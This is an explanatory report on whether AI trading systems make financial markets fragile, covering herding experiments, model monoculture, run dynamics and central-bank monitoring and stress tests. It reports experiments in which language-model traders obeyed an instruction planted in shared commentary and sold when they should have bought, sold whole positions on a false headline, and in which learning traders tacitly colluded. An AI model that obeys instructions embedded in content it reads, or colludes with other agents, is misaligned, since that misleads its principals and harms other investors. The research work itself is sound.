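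Results for mutual funds, which are much larger as a group, are mixed. A footnote in the IMF chapter cites a 2022 study by Chen and Ren, who found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than funds run by people, and that this helped them perform better. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, however, describes high turnover as inherent in machine-learning strategies. High turnover may therefore be typical of some AI strategies and fund types but not of AI investing in general.

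### Model monoculture

Speed is most dangerous when traders also move together. This could happen if most institutions rely on the same few AI models and data sources, a situation called model monoculture. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, give several reasons to expect it. Only the largest institutions can afford to build the most advanced models, so most others will buy from a handful of suppliers. Firms will copy whichever models do best. Even models built separately are often trained on similar data and for the same goal, profit. The economists argue that a shared view of risk could then lead even pension funds and hedge funds, which invest for different purposes, to make similar decisions.

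Competition gives funds a reason to look for signals their rivals have missed, because a signal that everyone trades on soon stops making money. But in a crisis, funds may all need cash at the same time, which makes the differences between their models matter less. Correlations from calm years can therefore understate the danger, as quantitative funds discovered in 2007.

The best evidence from real portfolios comes from *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (Leung, Wong and Lu, 2025), a paper by researchers at Hong Kong's central banking authority. They used language models to search fund prospectuses for signs that AI helped make investment decisions. They then matched 2,698 AI-driven share funds with 2,374 similar funds that didn't use AI, and followed their monthly holdings from January 2022 to June 2024. When the other AI funds together increased their holding of an asset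 by 1%, an AI fund typically increased its own by 0.18%. Among the funds that didn't use AI, the figure was 0.14%, so AI funds moved together only slightly more.

The AI funds also behaved very differently from one another under stress, which the researchers defined as the 25% of months with the highest expected volatility in US shares. Funds that used AI to gauge market sentiment cut their holdings of risky assets by about 11%. Funds that used it to predict what assets were worth increased theirs by about 2%, while funds without AI cut theirs by about 2%. Of the AI funds, 88% predicted values and only 15% analysed sentiment, with some doing both, so a supervisor who expected them all to sell would have been wrong about many that were buying.

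Leung and colleagues warn that prospectuses may be inaccurate and that people probably still made some of the funds' decisions. The stressed months came mainly from the 2022 rise in US interest rates, which was a milder test than a panic. Monthly data also can't show what the funds would do in the first ten minutes of a panic.

The evidence from hedge funds is more confusing. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2025) finds that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds move together less than those of their peers. A summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, gives average correlations of 0.021 between AI-driven funds and 0.124 between the others (*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, 2026). By the formula above, 100 AI-driven funds would count as about 32 independent funds, and 100 of the others as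 about 8. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula needs correlations between orders and the study measured returns. The AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024.

An August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* had reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more. Because the finding reversed between drafts, it is a poor basis for either alarm or reassurance. Meng and Chen (2026) report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the portfolios were simulated, with settings based on patterns in real filings. Experiments that place AI traders in artificial markets also test whether they act alike.

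### To run or to stay

AI could also speed up a crisis from inside a bank. Suppose an AI system manages a bank's liquidity, and a large fund fails. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the bank then has two basic options, to run or to stay. If the trouble will pass, the bank does best to stay, carrying on as before or even buying what others are selling in a panic. If a crisis is coming, it does best to run by selling risky assets and withdrawing its money from others. The first bank to run gets the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt.

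AI systems face the same choice as human treasurers, whether to stay in the market or pull out, but they can make it and act on it faster. If the systems at many banks stay, they absorb the shock quickly and calm the market. If they pull out, each tries to do so before the others, and a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a simple model in which each trader either stays in the market or runs. Staying always costs *c* and pays *b* only if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches θ, so a low θ means a fragile system. Nobody knows θ exactly or can see what the others will do. An undecided trader treats every possible share of runners as equally likely, so the chance that the share is below θ, and a crisis is avoided,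 is θ. The expected gain from staying is therefore *b*θ − *c*, which is zero when θ equals *c*/*b*. If θ is lower than that, traders run.

Speed changes the threshold. Suppose AI systems, a share μ of all traders, always get out in time when they run, while humans succeed only with probability *p*. The threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × ((1 − μ)p + μ)

If *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with only human traders and 0.4 when half are AI systems. A system that collapses if 35% of traders run would therefore survive with only human traders, but would collapse under the same shock if half the traders were AI systems.

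In the model, better information makes behaviour closer to all or nothing without moving the threshold. Needless runs are rarer when the system is sound, and nearly everyone runs when it isn't. The two economists therefore expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones. If they are right, a central bank could learn little from years of calm markets about whether AI had made the system safer.

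The model applies more to banks than to stock exchanges because its result depends on fast AI replacing slow people, and ordinary programs have already replaced most of the people in share trading. People still slow down more of the decisions in bank treasuries and in lending between banks. The model also assumes that AI systems can act freely, but a bank can limit how much its system may sell without approval. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that competition will weaken such limits, because firms that take people out of the process gain an advantage. Few firms have done so yet.

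### Do the existing brakes suit faster markets?

Circuit breakers are rules that pause trading after a large price move. US exchanges brought in rules after the 2010 crash that stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. Separate limits stop individual shares from trading too far from their recent average price, and trading in a share pauses if it stays at its limit for 15 seconds.

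A pause gives slower investors time to look for bargains, which lowers *k*. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough for prices to steady and start recovering. But a pause doesn't make the traders less alike, and their models may produce the same answer afterwards. Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within the week, after they ended trading early on two of the first four days. Fast AI systems that had learned the threshold could worsen a rush to sell before a halt.

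The price limits on individual shares probably suit fast markets better than the market-wide halts, because they block extreme trades immediately. The larger gap in protection is in over-the-counter markets, where dealers trade directly with their customers and no central exchange can pause trading. Most bonds and currencies trade this way. For these markets, the IMF recommends better data on transactions, stronger incentives for market makers to keep trading, and more use of clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and guarantee that both get paid. It also asks authorities to consider resetting circuit breakers for AI-driven trading, but it doesn't propose new thresholds and warns that badly designed circuit breakers can increase volatility.

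Margin rules are harder to get right, because the same rule can prevent a crash or make one worse. Clearing houses collect initial margin, a deposit against possible future losses, and variation margin, regular payments to cover losses that have already happened. A high initial margin in calm times limits how much traders can borrow. But if a clearing house raises it during a crash, traders have to find cash and may sell assets to get it.

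Faster markets put more strain on these deposits. Suppose a clearing house holds 6% initial margin on a contract, and the price falls 12% over five days. Traders pay their losses daily, so the deposit remains available. If the 12% fall comes in one afternoon and a trader then defaults, the deposit covers only half the loss. The IMF wants authorities and clearing houses to review margins for such moves, check that traders can meet large, sudden margin calls, and look for ways to avoid steep margin increases during a crisis.

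Danielsson and Uthemann would go further and have central banks lend automatically once market indicators reach preset levels, because officials may not have time to meet. An AI system that expected this help would also have less reason to run. But banks may take more risks if they can count on a rescue, so the two economists suggest agreeing in advance what collateral borrowers must provide and how far the central bank will discount its value.

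## Do AI traders act alike?

Researchers have not established from real fund data whether AI traders act alike, so they have put language models into experiments and artificial markets, where they control what each trader knows. Much of the apparent contradiction in the results comes from differences in the information the traders get. AI traders follow the crowd less than people do when each has private information, but they make the same mistake when they all read the same misleading text.

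### Herding less than people

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd in the narrow sense of ignoring their own information to follow the market. They repeated a 2009 experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. An asset with a starting price of 50 turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal of its value that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the current price and all earlier trades, and then choose to buy, sell or stay out. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents and averaged the results of four models: Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

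The models acted on their own signal 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where traders could not be sure that the asset's value had changed, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded. When they ignored their signal and traded anyway, they traded against the crowd.

Herding explains less of the gap than it seems to, because the professionals herded in only 5–6% of their decisions. More often, they refused to trade regardless of their signal, or acted on one signal but not the other.

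The models also avoided herding partly by mistake. An updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), gives an example in which earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The correct values, which also reflect the information in the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way.

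When Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents such guidance. This sort of herding moves prices towards the true value, but it still sends many orders in the same direction at once, and the trades can reverse quickly when new information arrives.

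The averages also hide large differences between models. In the basic version, Llama 3 followed its own signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%. Models followed their signals 99% of the time when good news was labelled green and bad news red, but only 51% when the researchers swapped the colours. After the swap, the models did the opposite of what their signals implied in a quarter of decisions. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact percentages are of little use for predicting how the agents a firm could use today would behave.

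### When everyone reads the same thing

Private signals rule out the situation that worries Adrian most, in which many systems respond to the same news. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, contrasts the Federal Reserve result with a study called *Fin-Bias*, which found that language models largely copy whatever analyst rating appears in the report they are reading, even a fake one. Thousands of agents may read the same report. If they all adopt its rating, they will trade alike without looking at each other's trades, which is not herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

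*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of shared information. It used an artificial market for one asset, run for 100 rounds. The asset's fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fair value. The other participants were noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

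Each market used copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The AI traders acted very much alike, and this made the market work better. As they replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and fair value shrank steadily for all three models. With only AI traders, the gap was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously, so its orders corrected the price more slowly.

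This was an easy test, since traders who know roughly what an asset is worth should beat traders who act at random. Ross and colleagues made it harder by adding eight pieces of commentary that every AI trader read in every round. In one version, the commentary was general and mixed. In the other, all eight pieces contained a claim that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure.

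Mixed commentary did no harm, and every order pushed the price towards fair value. With the misleading commentary, the gap between price and fair value grew as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Suppose the price is $100 and the true value has just risen to $120. An AI trader that accepts the misleading commentary and cuts its estimate by a quarter values the asset at $90, so it sells when it should buy. With this commentary, the share of orders that pushed the price towards fair value was only 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

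The experiment partly measured obedience, because the commentary included an instruction. No trader had access to a source that contradicted the commentary. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times and do not report the number of agents in a market. Real traders learn from their losses, and someone who recognised the error could profit by trading against it.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reach a similar result with a single false headline. They gave one position to each of three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their entire position after reading the headline. They then simulated a market of agents that decide as these models did. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. In 300 runs with the headline, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies never started, which is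 a reason to be cautious about relying on price limits for individual shares.

The crash depends heavily on how the agents place their orders. Each sells everything in one order, and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle, while a large fund would normally spread out its sales. The crashes disappeared when Wang and Saxena added automatic halts and loss limits outside the model. People have also fallen for false news. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The same release also fooled all three models.

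### How alike are different models?

If the danger is that thousands of copies of one model make the same mistakes together, using different models should help. The evidence suggests it helps somewhat.

Wang and Saxena point to a calculation that ten AI forecasters can be worth about 1.4 independent ones. It comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They set up artificial prediction markets, in which ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to 50 two-choice questions. The formula for the effective number of independent traders also works for forecasters, and it can be solved for the correlation between their errors:

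ρ = (10/1.4 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.68

At this correlation, the copies mostly get the same questions wrong. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. Increasing the number of agents from five to 40 made no difference.

In separate runs with four model families, forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Using different models therefore helps, but ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 count as only 2.2 independent ones.

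Begin and colleagues also identified preference tuning as a likely cause. This late stage of training teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger. It also made the larger version considerably more accurate, so developers have no reason to leave it out. The main weakness is that the study used quiz questions chosen because they play on common misconceptions, and models that hold the same popular belief about health may still disagree about a share price.

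Ross and colleagues tested how similarly seven models make financial decisions by showing them the same 64 market situations, which varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then compared what remained. These remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. A pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test and whether the same company made both models together explained 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs. Having the same maker had no clear effect by itself.

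Their figures imply an average correlation of nearly 0.5, so however many models were trading, they would count as only about two independent traders. But some of the similarity may be sensible. If a falling trend is a good reason to sell, two capable models should both sell, and the method counts this as correlated behaviour. A weak model with erratic answers will also correlate poorly with the others. The link with capability rests on less evidence than the 21 pairs suggest, because they come from just seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

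Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more suppliers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Begin and colleagues got their largest improvement by mixing models, but they made a different comparison. Replacing copies of one model with several different models makes errors less alike. Once all the models are different, whether they come from the same company seems to matter little.

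Wang and Saxena cite two more studies. One found that eight language models' predictions of share prices tend to move together, though accurate predictions would too. The other, Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026), replayed market events to AI agents and found that shared prompts concentrated their trades. Firms that buy the same trading product may well use the same prompts without knowing it.

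### Two tests at live prices

For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek every day from February to November 2026 whether to buy or sell up to 24 large US-listed shares, mostly in technology. In 97% of the cases where all three models gave a recommendation on the same share, all three recommendations were to buy. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models.

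That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Zhang leaves out every case in which a model answered "hold". DeepSeek recommended selling in 27% of its calls. Most of those sell recommendations must have come when at least one other model had no buy or sell recommendation to compare. The data also come from one person's trading system and include only one large sell-off.

Even so, the models tended to recommend buying. After the market had fallen over the previous month, 96% of the three-way results were still unanimous recommendations to buy. Investors who followed them would have lost money together in the autumn, when Nvidia fell 47% in six weeks, but they would not have joined a rush to sell.

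In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money and had them manage whole portfolios, trading at real prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on four recent models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had five groups of ten agents. Agents in one group worked in isolation, while those in the other four could read each other's messages or notes.

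Communication made the agents in some groups invest much more alike. The researchers measured the share of money that two agents held in the same assets, excluding a fund that tracked the S&P 500. Among DeepSeek agents, this overlap averaged 14% in the isolated group and 30–40% in the groups that communicated. It rose similarly in Grok's three message-board groups, but in a fourth Grok group, which shared notes, several agents avoided certain stocks because their peers already held them. The Sol agents put most of their money into the index fund whether or not they could communicate.

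Agents also made similar trades without any contact. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten in isolation, and five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. The agents had the same model, instructions and tools, and had probably read much the same news. An investigator who saw such trades in a real market might suspect coordination.

Fayaz and colleagues tested only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so chance could explain some of the differences. All the agents used the same set of models for research, which probably made them more alike. The agents traded with pretend money, so their orders could not move prices and their selling could not make a fall worse.

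### Bubbles

A price can also rise too far because traders buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price. Economists have studied such bubbles for decades by having people trade an asset whose true value they can work out. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments with language models, using copies of one model in some markets and a mixture in others. The AI traders' strategies varied less than people's do, but the traders did not reliably produce large bubbles. As in the simulation with accurate fair-value estimates, similar traders kept prices reasonable because their estimates of the asset's value were roughly right.

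A year later, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reported the opposite from simulated auctions with fourteen frontier models. The agents expected recent price rises to continue and bought on that expectation, producing bubbles much like those in human experiments. The bubbles shrank when prompts warned against this habit and grew when prompts encouraged it. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that outcomes in markets with AI traders varied so widely that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. These results suggest that small choices in how a firm instructs its agents can matter as much as the model it picks.

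### Learning to collude

At Sintra, Adrian raised the separate worry that AI agents might learn to collude. Colluding traders act together because each has learned that restraint is profitable. They can do this without having the same information or the same mistaken beliefs.

Suppose two traders discover that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $11,100. If both hold back and buy 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each makes $12,500. But if only one holds back, the other can buy 3,750 and make about $14,100, so both will keep holding back only if something discourages them from buying more.

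Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether AI traders would learn such restraint on their own. Their simulated traders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that bring the most reward. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the traders reacted too weakly to their information and earned more than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

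The trading programs learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, each program learned that if it bought aggressively, the others would do the same, making the strategy unprofitable. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and informed traders did not know too much more than others. The second way, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", works even in efficient markets because all the programs learn in the same flawed way. For example, a program might make one large trade, lose money through bad luck and rarely try a large trade again. If every program does this, they all end up trading timidly.

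Collusion of this kind would do different damage from a crash. Prices would reflect news more slowly (in the example, the share stops at $105 although it is worth $110), and other investors would find it harder to trade. The main doubt is whether the result would hold in a real market, where rivals come and go and change their methods. The simulated traders were also much simpler than language models, but Ren and colleagues report related behaviour in those models too, including an experiment in which AI sellers at an auction colluded much more when they could message each other.

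### Why the results differ

Comparisons within a single study are the most useful for explaining the conflict, because the researchers changed one thing and kept most other things the same.

| What the researchers changed | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made shared commentary misleading | Ross and colleagues | All orders moved the price towards fair value | 42–68% did |
| Replaced copies of one model with different models | Begin and colleagues | Error correlation of 0.68 | 0.40 |
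| Gave copies of one model ten different roles | Begin and colleagues | Error correlation of 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Let DeepSeek agents read each other's messages or notes | Fayaz and colleagues | 14% overlap in holdings | 30–40% |
| Explained how to maximise profit | Hansen and Lee | No herding | Herding in 47% of decisions |

In the Federal Reserve experiments, the agents' signals were private and often differed, so agents that relied on them made different trades. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, every agent read the same commentary, so the same tendency to trust the information they were given led them all to make the same mistake. A model that ignores other traders can therefore look safe in the Federal Reserve experiments and dangerous in the simulation, even if it behaves the same way in both.

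The harm depends on whether the shared information is true. AI traders that agree and are right bring the price to its fair value sooner, so a supervisor who measured only how alike they are could mistake a healthy market for a fragile one. Adrian's warning is most convincing for false or ambiguous news that reaches everyone at once, especially if many firms use similar models and prompts. The experiments give much less support to the idea that AI traders will copy trades simply because others are making them.

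### From simulations to real markets

None of the experiments shows what AI traders do in a real market where their own orders move prices. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies a measure of herding to live trading by AI agents, although such measures have existed for decades. The two tests at live prices come closest, but Fayaz and colleagues used pretend money, and Zhang's main results concern recommendations. The Hong Kong study covered real funds, but AI probably didn't run them alone.

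Real trading offers some indirect evidence. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by J. Wang, which found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. This would happen if investors relied on the same models and made the same errors, though other changes in the market could have contributed. Wang and Saxena write that the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, so direct evidence may come soon.

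Simulated traders can also behave in ways that no sensible investor would. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two well-known market simulators by telling their agents to be increasingly cautious. In five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, orders at some point grew when they should have shrunk. In one case the average order rose from 0.26% of the investor's wealth to 2.1%. Adding more agents didn't consistently bring the simulated market closer to the real one. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed researchers' tests of 80 AI trading systems and found that only 47 explicitly included trading costs.

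No experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more in a crisis, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). This is the most important gap in the evidence. Zhang's models agreed about as often after a fall as in calm markets, but they were only giving advice, so they had no lenders demanding cash and no losses that could force them to sell.

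## How can a central bank detect and test for these market risks?

Supervisors have very little data on how many funds would sell on the same signal. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of its members, with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but only a few collected any on whether AI makes markets move together. Fewer than half gathered data every year, and none did so more than once a year.

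### What authorities know now

Most authorities send firms a questionnaire, which is often voluntary. Definitions of AI vary between countries, and firms classify their models differently. A bank that buys a model and adapts it may report it as either bought or built in-house. If the bank reports it as built in-house, the data won't show that it relies on the supplier.

Public sources are cheaper and sometimes more current. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and researchers also count patents, job advertisements and mentions of AI in fund documents. But these sources mainly measure adoption. For example, the largest US banks filed over 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but a central bank can't tell from that count what those banks would sell in a crash.

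To monitor market correlations, the FSB suggests tracking how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model, what features and training data those models share, and how much autonomy AI has in important markets. It also suggests looking for statistical links between AI use and price movements. In an early example, a 2024 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. Outages are useful for this kind of test because their timing is usually unrelated to financial news.

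The FSB describes all of these as proxies. In October 2025 it said that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact or stress test results, were not available.

### What an AI inventory would record

An AI inventory lists the AI systems a firm uses. The FSB suggests sorting the entries by financial activity, type of AI and importance to the firm. To help with market risk, an entry would need more detail. For a fund's bond-trading system, it might look like this:

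| Field | Invented example | What a supervisor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and size | Trades government bonds; $3 billion portfolio | How much the fund could sell, and in which market |
| Model | Language model from an outside supplier, with version number | Which other funds run the same model |
| Data | One commercial news feed | Which funds a single false report could mislead |
| Objective | Highest return over five days, within a loss limit | What might make the system sell |
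| Autonomy | Up to $50 million an hour without approval | How much it could sell before a person steps in |
| Automatic stop | After a 2% loss in one day | When it would also stop buying |

Suppose 40 funds file such entries, and 15 name the same model and news feed. If each of those 15 can sell $50 million an hour without approval, together they could sell $750 million in the first hour after a misleading headline. A central bank that only counted the funds using AI would miss this risk.

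The inventory still can't show whether the 15 would sell together. In the experiments, copies of one model made less similar errors once researchers gave them different roles, while capable models from different companies often made similar trades. A supervisor who looked only for shared suppliers would therefore flag some groups that wouldn't trade alike and miss some that would.

Hedge funds and specialised trading firms do much of the fast trading but are the hardest to monitor. Many fall outside bank supervisors' authority, and some operate from other countries. Large American investment managers publish their US shareholdings each quarter, but these reports can appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends and leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall.

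Central banks therefore often study these funds through the banks and markets that finance them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), for example, examines hedge funds' presence in euro-area government bonds through the repo market, where investors borrow cash against bonds. Central banks also talk to traders. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank holds meetings to learn how firms outside its regulatory reach use AI.

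Such conversations can help explain a market move after it happens. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing. The Bank would need data on positions to find out who would sell next time, and how much.

### Mapping correlation risk

The simplest measure is the overlap between two portfolios. For each asset, the central bank takes the smaller of the two funds' portfolio shares, then adds these up. Suppose Fund A has 50% of its money in Nvidia, 30% in government bonds and 20% in gold. Fund B has 40% in Nvidia, 10% in government bonds and 50% in bank shares. The overlap is 40% + 10%, or 50%.

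If two funds' portfolios overlap heavily, a forced sale by one will cause losses at the other, as happened to quantitative funds in August 2007. Measuring overlap won't identify funds that hold different portfolios but sell on the same signal, so a supervisor has to compare trades to find them.

Suppose Fund A's net purchases over five days are 10, −5, 5, −10 and 0, in millions of dollars, and Fund B's are 8, −6, 2, −4 and 0. Both average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the daily products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

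ρ = 160 / √(250 × 120) ≈ 0.92

The funds almost always trade in the same direction. European regulators have some of the data for this calculation because investment firms' transaction reports must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision. The identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm uses AI or which model it runs on, so a supervisor would have to match it with an inventory.

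For a whole group of funds, economists often use a measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992. It shows how one-sided trading in an asset is, compared with what chance would produce:

H = |B/N − p| − AF

Here *N* is the number of funds that traded the asset in a given period, *B* is the number that bought it, and *p* is the share of buyers across all assets in that period. *AF* is the average gap that would arise between *B*/*N* and *p* if every fund decided independently.

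If *p* is 0.5 and eight of the ten funds that traded a share were buyers, the gap is 0.3. Ten coin tosses would produce an average gap of 0.123, so *H* is 0.177. If 80 of 100 funds were buyers, the gap would still be 0.3, but 100 coin tosses would produce an average gap of only 0.040, so *H* would be 0.26.

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found an average *H* of only 0.027 among 769 American pension funds. If purchases and sales were equally common overall, this would mean 52.7% of the funds trading a typical share were on the same side. The measure counts funds without weighting them by the size of their trades. It also can't distinguish funds that copied each other from funds that reacted sensibly to the same news, so a supervisor would learn more by comparing funds that use AI with similar funds that don't.

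All three measures can mislead if the data come from calm periods. Suppose 100 traders each place a $10 million order every day, and their orders are unrelated on 95% of days and identical on the other 5%. A supervisor with data from a quiet year would measure a correlation of 0 and expect a typical gap of $100 million between buying and selling. With many years of data, the correlation would be 0.05 and the expected gap $244 million. On a day when the orders are identical, the gap would be $1 billion.

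Using only the bad days leaves little data, and the results can mislead. Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon showed in 2002 that correlations tend to rise in volatile markets even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed. If two funds react to the same news and also trade for reasons of their own, bigger news will make their trades look more alike. A supervisor could wrongly conclude that their AI models had started to behave differently.

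Supervisors have few days of market stress to study, but they can simulate more. Ross and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared different models' trades in the same market situations. A stress test could do the same with the systems that firms use.

### What speed and interaction change in a stress test

A conventional bank stress test covers several years. The authority sets a path for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and either the authority or each bank calculates the losses, usually in quarterly or annual steps. For example, a bank might have $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital. If 6% of the loans default and the bank recovers half of that money, it loses $3 million of its capital, before counting its other income.

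Long time steps in a stress test suit loans, which go bad over months, but they can hide a trading problem. Suppose funds have to sell $12 billion of bonds, and buyers can absorb $2 billion a day without a large fall in price. If the funds spread their sales over twelve days, they sell $1 billion a day and find enough buyers. If they all try to sell in one day, $10 billion is left unsold. The price must then fall until new buyers arrive, and funds that need cash for margin calls may not get it in time. A test with quarterly steps would compare the $12 billion with about 63 trading days of buying, or $126 billion, and show no problem.

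Testing each fund separately can hide the problem too. Suppose the $12 billion comes from twelve funds that each have to sell $1 billion.

| What the test assumes | Total sales | Buyers absorb | Left unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fund sells in one day | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Twelve funds sell over twelve days | $12 billion | $12 billion | $0 |
| Twelve funds sell on the same day | $12 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
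| Twelve funds sell on the same day and buyers cut back by half | $12 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion |

In the first row, every fund passes its own test. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the same point about AI: firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even where supervisors manage each firm's risks well.

The Bank can already test how firms' responses interact by using a system-wide exploratory scenario. The first one involved about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. Each firm said how it would respond to a market shock, the Bank worked out how those responses would affect prices and other firms, and the firms then reconsidered. In an AI version, firms would have to run their trading systems on the scenario's prices and news and report the resulting orders, perhaps minute by minute, instead of relying on staff to predict what the systems would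 do.

### Which AI tests has anyone promised?

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises financial policy, recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable.

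Breeden replied on 1 April. She rejected the MPs' charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She did not promise the test they had asked for, but described economic scenarios that would inform the Bank's other stress tests, AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, and simulations of herding by AI agents.

By late 2026 the Bank had several exercises under way or planned, but none that would run firms' own trading systems through a market shock.

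| Exercise | Status | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide scenario on private markets | Under way, ends in 2027 | A fall in the value of AI companies is part of the shock |
| Next system-wide scenario | Undecided | Turmoil caused by AI is one option |
| Cyber and operational stress test | Planned for 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI |
| Project Logos | Under way | Language models manage portfolios in a simulated market |

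The test the MPs wanted would most likely fall under the second row. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussions, who said the Bank had not decided and had other topics to choose from. The 2027 test is more certain, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes it as a test of how firms restore services such as payments after an incident. It may not detect the risk of herding, because traders can cause a crash this way even when all computer systems are working.

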